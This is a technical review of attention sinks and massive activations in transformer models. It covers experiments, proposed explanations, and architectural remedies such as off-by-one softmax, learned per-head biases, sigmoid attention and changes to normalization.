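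On ordinary text, the sink ratio was 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. Even a 14-million-parameter Pythia model had sinks. With random tokens in place of text, the ratio was still 91% in Llama-3-8B, so the sink does not depend on meaning.

When the input was a single repeated token, the ratio fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. These models encode only the distances between tokens, so all the tokens in such an input have identical vectors, and the first can't be distinguished from the rest. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position, and its ratio stayed at 62%.

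Gu and colleagues then trained their own models, with about 60 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens of text. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. The finished model had a sink ratio of 18.18%, much lower than in the large models. When they put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved to the second position. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every text, the sink formed there. Sinks therefore usually form at the first position but don't have to. Xiao and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the first position is usual: all later tokens can see the first one.

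### Surplus weight and places to put it

The simplest explanation of sinks is that a head with no relevant token to attend to puts its surplus weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens, so their dot products are large. The first token's key therefore acts as a constant bias that raises that token's score for every query.

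If this is right, a head with another outlet for its surplus weight should not put that weight on the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding different outlets to their 60-million-parameter models and training each version from scratch. The table gives the sink ratio for the outlet and for the first token of the text.

| Change | Outlet (%) | First token (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
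| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token before the text | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in every head | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Learned key, with a value of zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only, added to the head's output | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

All three versions with a learned key moved the sink off the first token, and the version without one did not. The outlet with a zero value absorbed as much attention as the others, even though attending to it adds nothing to a head's output. The outlets also had a much higher sink ratio than the first token had in the unmodified model, so training makes more use of an outlet when the design supplies a good one.

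The length of the outlet's value vector also matters. When Gu and colleagues fixed it at 5 instead of zero, the outlet's sink ratio fell to 44%. At length 20, the ratio was 1.5%, and 26% of heads used the first token as a sink again. The loss hardly changed. Attention to a long value vector would add something to the output that the rest of the model has to cancel, so training favoured whichever target added little.

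The learned key and value came from earlier work on massive activations, which often occur at the same token as a sink. In Gu and colleagues' models, the massive activations also disappeared when the heads had a learned key.

Models that process both images and text also support the surplus explanation. In some of them, image tokens act as sinks too. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when one of these image sinks is removed from a model with full attention, its weight moves to the text sink and the answers stay nearly the same, as expected if the weight had no use. Earlier work had treated the attention on image sinks as misplaced and tried to move it to the relevant part of the image.

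### A way for a head to do nothing

A more specific version of the surplus explanation is that a sink lets a head switch itself off. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. Among the value vectors they plotted, the start token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise. Another group found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token in encyclopedia text.

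In 2026 a mathematical result showed that, for this kind of behaviour, softmax leaves no alternative. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, defined a small artificial task. Each text has a start token with fixed content, one trigger token, and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. For a single attention layer, the argument runs as follows:

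1. At an ordinary position the output must be close to zero, but the weights still add up to 1.
2. If a noticeable share of the weight falls on tokens with random content, the output can be close to zero only if the value matrix turns that content into vectors close to zero.
3. The same value matrix has to work at the trigger, where the output must reproduce the content. If the matrix had erased it, two texts with different content would give the same output there, and at least one would be wrong.
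4. Nearly all the weight at ordinary positions must therefore go to the start token, whose content is always the same and can safely become zero.

Ran-Milo proved that as the error on the task approaches zero, the weight on the start token at every ordinary position approaches 1. He also proved that a different kind of attention solves the task perfectly without giving the start token any weight. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and then divides by the number of positions. Small trained models behaved as predicted.

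The proof applies to any attention whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases the weight of the others. For networks with several layers, it guarantees a sink only in one layer and at one ordinary position, whereas sinks were measured in 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B. The task also requires an output of almost exactly zero, while a real language model can tolerate a small unwanted contribution from a head. This may be why Sun and colleagues could suppress sinks in their 7-billion-parameter models without making them worse at predicting text.

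Sinks are not essential in image generators either. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that intervening on the tokens that drew the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3 did not reduce image quality. Those tokens were almost never the first in the sequence, with an overlap of less than 0.1%. Such models are trained differently from language models in many ways, so the result shows only that heavy attention to one token is not always necessary.

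### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues proposed a broader reason why a model would benefit from switching off many heads. Each attention layer mixes other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. After many layers, the vectors of different tokens can become too similar to be useful, a problem known as over-mixing. The problem is worse in longer texts because there are more tokens to mix.

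They derived a limit on how far a small change in one token can affect another. If $v_i^{(0)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the input and $v_j^{(L)}$ that of token $j$ after $L$ layers, then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \bar\alpha^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the most sensitive layer. Each path carries information from token $i$ to token $j$, one step per layer, and $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight at each step, summed over the heads, with an extra term where the information stays with its token. A path with a weight of 0.1 at each of three steps contributes 0.001 to the sum. If a sink takes 90% of the attention at every step, the weights fall to 0.01 and the path contributes 0.000001. The formula is an upper bound, and it ignores that changing a token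 also changes the attention weights.

The idea was tested in a real model, Gemma 7B, by changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors of the other tokens changed. Without the start token, the effect spread much further and the attention maps became much smoother, with weight distributed over many tokens.

This experiment does not separate the explanations, however. Google trained Gemma with the start token, so deleting it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, as deleting the first token from the cache did for Llama-2. Barbero and colleagues' own training runs show that this can greatly increase the loss. A model of 120 million parameters, trained with the same start token always in the first position, reached a loss of 2.69, and removing the token at test time raised it to 7.56. Another model, trained without a fixed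 start token, used whatever came first as its sink, and its loss barely changed when the text began differently (2.69 against 2.70).

The over-mixing account predicts more attention sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in 120-million-parameter models trained on 128-token texts. With longer training texts, the sink ratio rose until it levelled off, though final losses were similar. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, they found that the share of heads giving the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The surplus account could explain both results just as well. A longer text contains more tokens irrelevant to any given head, and a model with 16,128 heads probably has more specialized heads that are rarely needed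 than one with 1,024.

Li (2026) gives more direct evidence in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, which describes the sinks as dampers. Li took the attention weights of every head in three language models and calculated how much a difference between tokens could grow if the model applied the same weights repeatedly. For comparison, he shuffled each token's weights among the tokens it can see, which keeps the weights equally concentrated but destroys their pattern. Differences could grow significantly less with the real weights than with the shuffled ones in 125 of 144 heads of GPT-2, 330 of 384 heads of Pythia-410m and 1,021 of 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B.

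He then held down the three coordinates that carry Llama-3-8B's massive activations. The sink disappeared, and the median amplification measure rose from 1.4 to 7.4. In the other two models, neither the sinks nor the damping depended on such coordinates.

This supports the claim that sinks limit mixing, but not the claim that a model would collapse without them. Li also repeated the calculation for GPT-2 with the residual connections included, which let each token keep its own vector, and found that differences between tokens survived all 12 layers. Barbero and colleagues' account may be right about what sinks do but overstate how much a model needs them. A head that is switched off also mixes nothing, so the accounts describe much the same behaviour, one in a single head and the other in the whole network.

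### Adding 1 to the denominator

Miller proposed the cheapest outlet in 2023, in the same blog post that complained about weights having to sum to 1. He added 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{1 + \sum_i e^{a_i}}$$

Suppose a head can read three tokens, each with a logit of −4. Each exponential is 0.0183, and the three add up to 0.055. Plain softmax divides by 0.055 and gives each token a third of the weight. Miller's version divides by 1.055, so each token gets 1.7% and all three together get 5.2%, leaving 94.8% unassigned. If one of the three logits rises to 4, that token gets 98% of the weight, so the head still works almost normally when it finds a match.

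Plain softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but here their absolute level also matters. Three equal logits receive a total weight of 5% if each is −4, 75% if each is 0, and 99% if each is 4. The model can therefore learn to control how much a head contributes by raising or lowering its logits.

Xiao and colleagues pointed out that adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a token whose key and value are both zero, because a zero key always gives a logit of 0 and $e^0 = 1$. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with this change, and it still relied on the first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 with no initial tokens in the cache and 19.90 with one, compared with 18.49 for the ordinary model with one. It needed four initial tokens to reach 18.01.

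Neither group directly tested why this failed when Gu and colleagues' learned key with a zero value succeeded. One likely reason is that a learned key has a different dot product with each query, so the model can give the outlet a high logit for some tokens and a low one for others. In contrast, Miller's outlet has a logit of 0 for every query in every head.

### Released models with a built-in outlet

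OpenAI used a version of Miller's idea in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models from August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives it one sentence. Each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", which lets the head pay no attention to any token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) writes this as a learned number $s$ for each head, with $e^s$ taking the place of the 1:

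$$A_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_i e^{a_i}}$$

If training sets $s$ to 2, three tokens with logits of 0 get 29% of the weight in total, compared with 75% in Miller's version. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so one $s$ per head adds 2,304 parameters to its 116.8 billion. *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that the model discards the share that goes to $s$ before multiplying the weights by the values and does not rescale the rest, so a head can output almost nothing.

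The model card's architecture section does not compare the models with and without the bias. Later descriptions claim more than the card does. "Affine-Scaled Attention" says that the change reportedly improved training stability. MIT HAN Lab writes that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to Xiao's work, but the card cites that work together with Miller's post and calls the design similar to both.

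The architecture of gpt-oss suggests a reason for using a learned bias. Half of its attention layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so later in a longer text their heads cannot attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues had found that in models with such windows, the first token inside the window does not become the sink. The learned bias gives these heads somewhere to put excess attention at any position in the text.

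MiMo-V2-Flash, released by the Chinese company Xiaomi, also mixes windowed attention layers with full ones and uses the gpt-oss formula. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the bias greatly improved such mixed models, which matched or even beat models with full attention in every layer, but that the theory behind it is still unsettled. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash as the models that use a bias in the denominator.

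The outlet does not always replace the first token as the sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined the smaller gpt-oss model and still found sinks at the start token. Their strength varied from layer to layer, probably because only the full-attention layers can attend to the start of the text. The paper hypothesizes that the model keeps using the start token to add a constant to the output because the outlet has no value vector and can't do this. But Gu and colleagues' learned key also had a value of zero, and in their small models it completely removed the sink at the first token. The outlet's fixed logit in gpt-oss may again be the more important difference, since $s$ is the same for every query.

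MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried the gpt-oss outlet while working on a form of attention that needs less computation. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the outlet absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in several others. The team left the outlet out of its final recipe because it added parameters and complexity without fully removing the original sink.

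### Sigmoid attention

All of these outlets keep softmax and give it somewhere to put unwanted weight. Sigmoid attention drops the shared sum altogether. Each token's weight depends only on its own logit:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j}}$$

Sigmoid attention gives three tokens with logits of −4 a weight of 0.018 each, or 0.054 in total, which is close to Miller's result. The two methods differ when several tokens match. With three logits of 4, sigmoid gives each token 0.98, for a total of 2.95, whereas the total in Miller's version can never exceed 1. A head's output under sigmoid attention therefore grows with the number of relevant tokens.

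Gu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model with sigmoid attention, and its sink ratio was 0.44%, compared with 18.18% for softmax. Sigmoid attention weights don't have to add up to 1, so they divided the weights by their sum for this measurement. In a second model, they made that division part of the attention itself, and the sink ratio rose to 30.24%. The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must add up to 1, which is strong evidence that this constraint is responsible for sinks.

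Dropping the constraint had little effect on quality. In the small models, the loss was 3.70 with sigmoid and 3.73 with softmax. At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07, so its perplexity was about 3% higher. The 1-billion-parameter sigmoid model's sink ratio was 2.46%, compared with 45.11% for softmax, and later fine-tuning caused no instability. The experiment does not show whether sigmoid's small disadvantage would grow in larger models.

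## Massive activations: how a few values grow thousands of times larger than the rest

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through Llama-2-7B and looked at the residual stream in a middle layer. Of its roughly 40,000 values, at most four were enormous. The largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. The researchers named these values massive activations and loosely defined them as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, which also stands out for the attention it receives.

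*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports massive activations in models from seven families, including some above 15,000 in Llama-2-70B. In each model, they occur in the same few coordinates whatever the text. In Llama-2-7B, these are coordinates 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096, and only the first token and the first full stop or line break have them. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token does. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

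In Llama-2-7B, massive activations are absent after layer 1, present after layer 2 and nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 (standard deviation 141.0) and the second averaged −1,507.0 (standard deviation 83.0).

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the model depends on these values, Sun and colleagues overwrote them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the calculation run as usual.

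| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The zeroing result alone would be open to the objection that a zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Replacing the massive activations with their means is more informative, because it shows that the model depends on these values being present and large, but not on their small variation from text to text.

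The researchers proposed that attention uses the constant. From layer 3 of Llama-2-7B onwards, the heads concentrate their attention on the two tokens with massive activations, and the vectors they take from those tokens are almost the same at every later position and in every text. In effect, each of these layers adds a fixed vector, called a bias, to its output.

If so, a model with a bias built into its attention should not need massive activations. The team trained three versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each: the standard design, one with a learned sink token before every text, and one with an extra learned key and value in every head, a design Gu and colleagues later tested against sinks. All three reached the same final score, 3.04, which the paper calls perplexity, though it is about the size of a typical loss for such a model. Massive activations disappeared only in the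 version with the learned key and value, where most of the attention went to the extra key, even in the first layers.

Three simpler designs failed to remove massive activations. One gave every head an extra key and value fixed at zero, which is equivalent to Miller's added 1 in the softmax denominator. Another added a learned entry to each query and key, and the last added a learned vector directly to each head's output. The last design's failure is hard to reconcile with the bias explanation, because that design already supplied a constant in the output. Gu and colleagues' experiments also fit this pattern, since a learned key with a value of zero drew attention away from the first token just as well. Having a target that heads can attend to selectively seems to matter more than the constant itself.

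### The same values in vision transformers

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, always in the same coordinates but on patches that changed from image to image. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, they were all in one of the four registers instead of in patches, and that register received most of the class token's attention.

The team then tested whether registers store information about the image. After every layer, they replaced all the registers with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet photos, so no information about the current image could pass through them. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% for the Small model, from 84.8% to 85.0% for Base and from 86.3% to 86.2% for Large, and stayed at 87.0% for Giant.

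That agrees with the experiment in which Jiang and colleagues gave a Base-size OpenCLIP model a constant key and value, and extends it to DINOv2 models of all four sizes. Registers work as constants for classifying ImageNet photos. Neither experiment tested finer distinctions, such as those between aircraft models.

### How one feed-forward block produces a spike

How can a value jump from ordinary size to 2,000 within one layer? Two years later, a different group led by another Sun traced the jump in Llama and Qwen models. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the affected tokens spike tokens, and describe what happens to them in four stages:

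1. In the first blocks, the future spike token has values of ordinary size.
2. An early feed-forward block adds extreme values in a few coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, it is the fourth of 64 blocks.
3. The residual stream carries these values onwards. Later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, which makes little difference.
4. A late block adds values of the same size and the opposite sign, which cancel the spike. In Llama-2-7B, it is block 62.

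The second stage depends on the two expanded vectors that SwiGLU multiplies together. One of the two first passes through a smooth function called SiLU, but for spike tokens SiLU leaves it almost unchanged. The block therefore multiplies two linear functions of its input, and the result grows with the square of the input instead of in proportion to it. For coordinate $k$ of the output,

$$y_k \approx \tilde h^{\top} S_k\, \tilde h$$

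where $\tilde h$ is the token's vector after RMSNorm and $S_k$ is a matrix that depends only on the block's weights. In the spiking coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $S_k$ is far larger than all the others, so the output depends almost entirely on how well the input lines up with a single direction $s$. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so

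$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

with $\theta$ the angle between the input and $s$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $d$ is 4,096. A vector pointing in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$, and the block adds 1 to coordinate $k$. For a token with a cosine of 0.7, it adds about 2,007. The second token is 45 times better aligned and gets a value 2,000 times larger. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call such a block a directional quadratic amplifier.

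A model's spiking coordinates all share nearly the same direction $s$ but have different eigenvalues, so they always spike together and their ratios to one another stay the same.

The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same fixed linear map to every first token, and that map turns its vector towards $s$. Of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary, 31,887 became spike tokens when placed first in a text. Most of the exceptions were characters that rarely appeared in the training data. Full stops and line breaks also line up with $s$, because some heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves and so treat them much like a first token.

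### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

RMSNorm rescales the token's vector before it enters the next block, which shrinks the spike. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, of which two are 2,000 and the rest are about 1. Its length is $\sqrt{2 \times 2000^2 + 4094} \approx 2{,}829$, so RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by $64/2829 \approx 0.0226$. The two large values become about 45 and the others about 0.02.

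Nearly everything that distinguished this token from others was in the 4,094 small values. If a second spike token has the same two large values but unrelated small ones, the cosine between the two vectors is still about 0.9995, an angle of less than 2 degrees. RMSNorm therefore turns all spike tokens into almost the same vector, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero.

A head computes a key by multiplying this vector by $W_K$. Because only two of the vector's entries are large, the key is approximately 45 times the sum of two rows of $W_K$, regardless of the token or text. Training can place this fixed key close to the queries of other tokens, so that its logit is high for all of them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in heads with attention sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to one another's keys. In heads without sinks, the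 queries are about equally far from both.

The worked example also suggests why zeroing the large values did so much damage in 2024. With those two values at zero, RMSNorm no longer shrinks the other 4,094, which come out at about 1 instead of 0.02. The head then gets the token's content, about 44 times larger than in training, instead of its fixed key.

### Removing the spikes and keeping the sinks

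To find out what a model needs, Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed the design of their 7-billion-parameter model, retrained it, and measured perplexity, the sink ratio and the largest value in the residual stream. Their sink ratio counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the head's attention on average, which is slightly broader than Gu and colleagues' measure.

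| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm with RMSNorm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, QK normalization variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{Norm}\big(F(\text{Norm}(h))\big)$$

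If learned factors are ignored, a block with 4,096 coordinates can then add at most 64 to each. One block can no longer create a spike of thousands, though several together can still build up hundreds. The largest value fell to about a seventh of its baseline value, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

The QK normalization variant normalizes only the queries and keys instead of the attention block's whole input. The spikes almost vanished in this variant, which the researchers took as confirmation that a model produces spikes mainly to influence its queries and keys. There may also be a simpler reason. Without the input normalization, a spike would reach the value vectors at full size and dominate the head's output, so training would discourage spikes.

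DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with tanh, applied to each coordinate separately with learned scales. With a scale of 1, tanh turns 2,000 into 1 and 1 into 0.76. A large coordinate no longer pushes the others towards zero, so spikes cannot produce the nearly constant vector that makes them useful. The largest value fell to 153, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. The model still used the first token as its sink and marked it in another way.

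So attention sinks do not need massive activations. The other experiments in the study include some that went the opposite way:

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 instead of 32 of 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
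| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, same for all tokens | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Without weight decay, the spikes became more than three times as large and sinks became rarer. When the team computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards, so that the model was never trained to predict from short texts, the spikes grew tenfold and the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. They concluded that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby words when its attention covers the whole text. However, they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, which weakens the experiment because this model had never been trained to predict at that length.

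Head dimension affected attention sinks more than any other ordinary design choice. A head with 8 dimensions has little room to keep the spike token's key apart from all other keys, and sinks nearly disappeared at that size. The sink ratio rose with each increase in dimension, up to 128. Smaller heads also made the model worse, so shrinking them is not a practical remedy.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1. Both sinks and spikes almost vanished, without raising perplexity, when the factor depended on the current token, but the sinks remained when it was the same for all tokens. This fits the idea that a head uses a sink to switch itself off for some tokens, since a gate can replace the sink only if its factor varies by token.

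The models retrained without SwiGLU still developed spikes. The largest value was 3,369 with a simpler function in its place, 688 with purely linear blocks and 637 with extra attention layers.

The study reports one number per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences in perplexity within the range of 9.8 to 10.1 may be noise. The researchers' side claim that the sink ratio is a sign of healthy training also looks doubtful, because when they kept the learning rate high to the end, the ratio rose to 56.8% but perplexity worsened to 10.7. The main result does not depend on such small differences, since the largest value changed by factors of 7 to 40 while the sink ratio stayed near or above its old level.

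### Accounts that make sinks depend on spikes

In another 2026 paper, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to layer 7. They found that the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block contributes because its learned factors are largest in the coordinates where the first token is already strong. The feed-forward block then amplifies the result into a spike. From there on, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. The researchers argue that this loss of variety, not softmax, causes attention sinks.

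*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the trigger further, to a single coordinate of the input to the spiking feed-forward block. If that coordinate's value is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the block's output reduces to a quadratic form that mixes a few columns of its last weight matrix, and those columns have the shape of the spike. This agrees well with the quadratic amplifier, and the two descriptions match if the direction $s$ lies nearly along one coordinate axis.

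These accounts largely agree on where the spike arises but disagree on whether sinks depend on it. The DynamicTanh model had the highest sink ratio of the four normalization designs but almost no spikes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spikes cause sinks. Shi and colleagues reject softmax as the cause, but in Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models, sinks disappeared when the weights no longer had to sum to 1, which is hard to reconcile with that rejection. Shi and colleagues also saw a sink in the attention of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward block that creates the spike. They attribute this sink to a rigid direction that had formed earlier, but if so, the sink does not begin with the spike.

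Most of the conflict disappears if the claim is limited to trained models with the usual architecture. In a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, attention heads use the first token's spike to locate their attention sink. If the architecture is changed before training so that heads can't use this spike, the model learns another way to form a sink.

Trained models differ in whether their attention sinks depend on massive activations. When Li suppressed the three largest coordinates, the sink disappeared in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m. In Llama, average attention to the start token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while the heads' attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. Normalization may explain part of the difference, since Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. GPT-2 also has a separate vector for each position, which may let its heads recognize the first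 token without a massive activation.

The intervention still raised the losses of all three models sharply, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while holding down three random coordinates added at most 0.18. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the massive activations must therefore matter for something other than sinks. Li's suggestion that models with LayerNorm have no comparably fragile coordinates seems right only for the sinks, since these models lost nearly as much of their ability to predict text. He tested eight texts and only the top three coordinates, and holding values down in every layer is a harsher change than overwriting them once.

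### Weight decay and the optimizer

Tracing a finished model does not explain why its spikes reach 2,000 and not 20 or 200,000. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed the values through training, both in their own models, which had at least 51 million parameters, and in the public checkpoints of the Pythia family. The spikes grew, peaked and then declined. The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halves the peak.

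They explain this as a balance. Let $m$ be the size of the spike, and suppose it is proportional to the weights that write it into the residual stream. At each step, weight decay pulls these weights down by an amount proportional to $\lambda m$, while training pushes them up. If the push weakens as $c/m$ for some constant $c$, growth stops when

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

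The researchers chose the $1/m$ to fit the measured peaks, so it is not an independent finding. The formula covers only the rise and the peak. During the decline, the weights kept growing while the spike shrank, and the reason is unknown. Still, the main prediction agrees with the 7-billion-parameter runs, where removing weight decay raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275.

The optimizer also matters. In Pythia, the raw gradients on the weights that write the spikes were far too weak to resist weight decay. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient, which turns a small but steady gradient into a full-sized step, and these larger steps were enough to overcome the decay. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who attributed the alignment of large values with single coordinates to the same per-weight scaling. They also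 cite Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with a different optimizer and did not get the usual outliers.

Chance determines which coordinates carry the spikes. Three copies of Pythia-410m, trained with different random seeds, had no top-three coordinates in common. In one copy, the coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. These results give some support to a 2024 guess by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who noticed that Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in coordinate 2070 and suggested that Mixtral started out as a copy of Mistral.

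This is consistent with the role of normalization. Pre-norm lets a spike persist and makes it useful, the optimizer and weight decay affect its size, and the random seed determines which coordinates it appears in.

Researchers disagree more directly about what the spikes are good for. Chen, Lin and Yao, whose theory McClendon and colleagues tested, argued that a spike protects the sink token from excessive gradients. During training, every token that attends to a sink sends a gradient back to it, so gradients accumulate there. RMSNorm shrinks the gradient passing back through it in proportion to the size of the token's vector. In the worked example, the spike raises the vector's root mean square from 1 to about 44, so the gradient becomes about 44 times smaller.

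When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, which fits the arithmetic. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only 5%, so in that small model the protection came from many coordinates together. But the DynamicTanh and sandwich-norm models had many sinks and much smaller spikes, and their perplexity was no worse. A model can evidently train well without this protection, though both designs also change how gradients flow, which may have made it unnecessary.

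### The cost in low-precision arithmetic

Massive activations make quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, less precise. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels. If these are spread evenly from −45 to 45 to cover the two massive values on the normalized spike token in the worked example, neighbouring levels are about 0.35 apart. The entries of all the ordinary tokens in the text, which have magnitudes around 1, would then have to share a handful of levels, and any with a magnitude below about 0.18 would become zero.

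Engineers can work around this by using a separate scale for each token, keeping the outliers in a more precise format, or rotating the vectors so that a spike spreads over many coordinates. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) mentions two other methods, which find the parts of a model where the spikes arise and leave them unquantized. Each method adds some complexity to a system meant to be fast and small.

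Floating-point formats handle large values better, but they have a maximum, which is about 65,500 in FP16. "A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs" recounts that activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceeded it, producing infinities during inference and invalid gradients during fine-tuning. The overflow came from an interaction between successive normalization steps, where the step at a layer's output produced the excessive values.

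This is a reason for caution about sandwich norm, which relies on the same kind of output normalization. The limit of 64 per block holds only if the learned factors are ignored, and training can make those factors large. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, the largest value stayed at 520, but the result may differ in a model with a different size or training recipe.

### Whether training suffers without the outliers

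Models trained from scratch without massive activations have done about as well as ordinary ones. GPT-2 with a learned key and value matched the standard version, and the 7-billion-parameter models with sandwich norm, DynamicTanh or a token-dependent gate had perplexities between 9.8 and 10.1, against 10.1 for the baseline. Mingjie Sun and colleagues left open whether a learned key and value would affect the stability of larger models. The 7-billion-parameter runs lasted only 5,000 steps, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured only perplexity, so they could have missed weaknesses in areas such as reasoning or handling very long texts.

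Finished models differ, as the zeroing experiments and Li's intervention showed. Training also seems to maintain existing spikes. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest one from a partly trained model and resumed training, it reappeared.

Shi and colleagues' WeMask method sets part of the first token's vector to zero before it enters each later attention block, starting with the coordinates that have the largest RMSNorm factors. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five tasks rose slightly, from 64.43% to 64.91%, with 10% of the coordinates masked, and fell to 37.89% with all of them masked.

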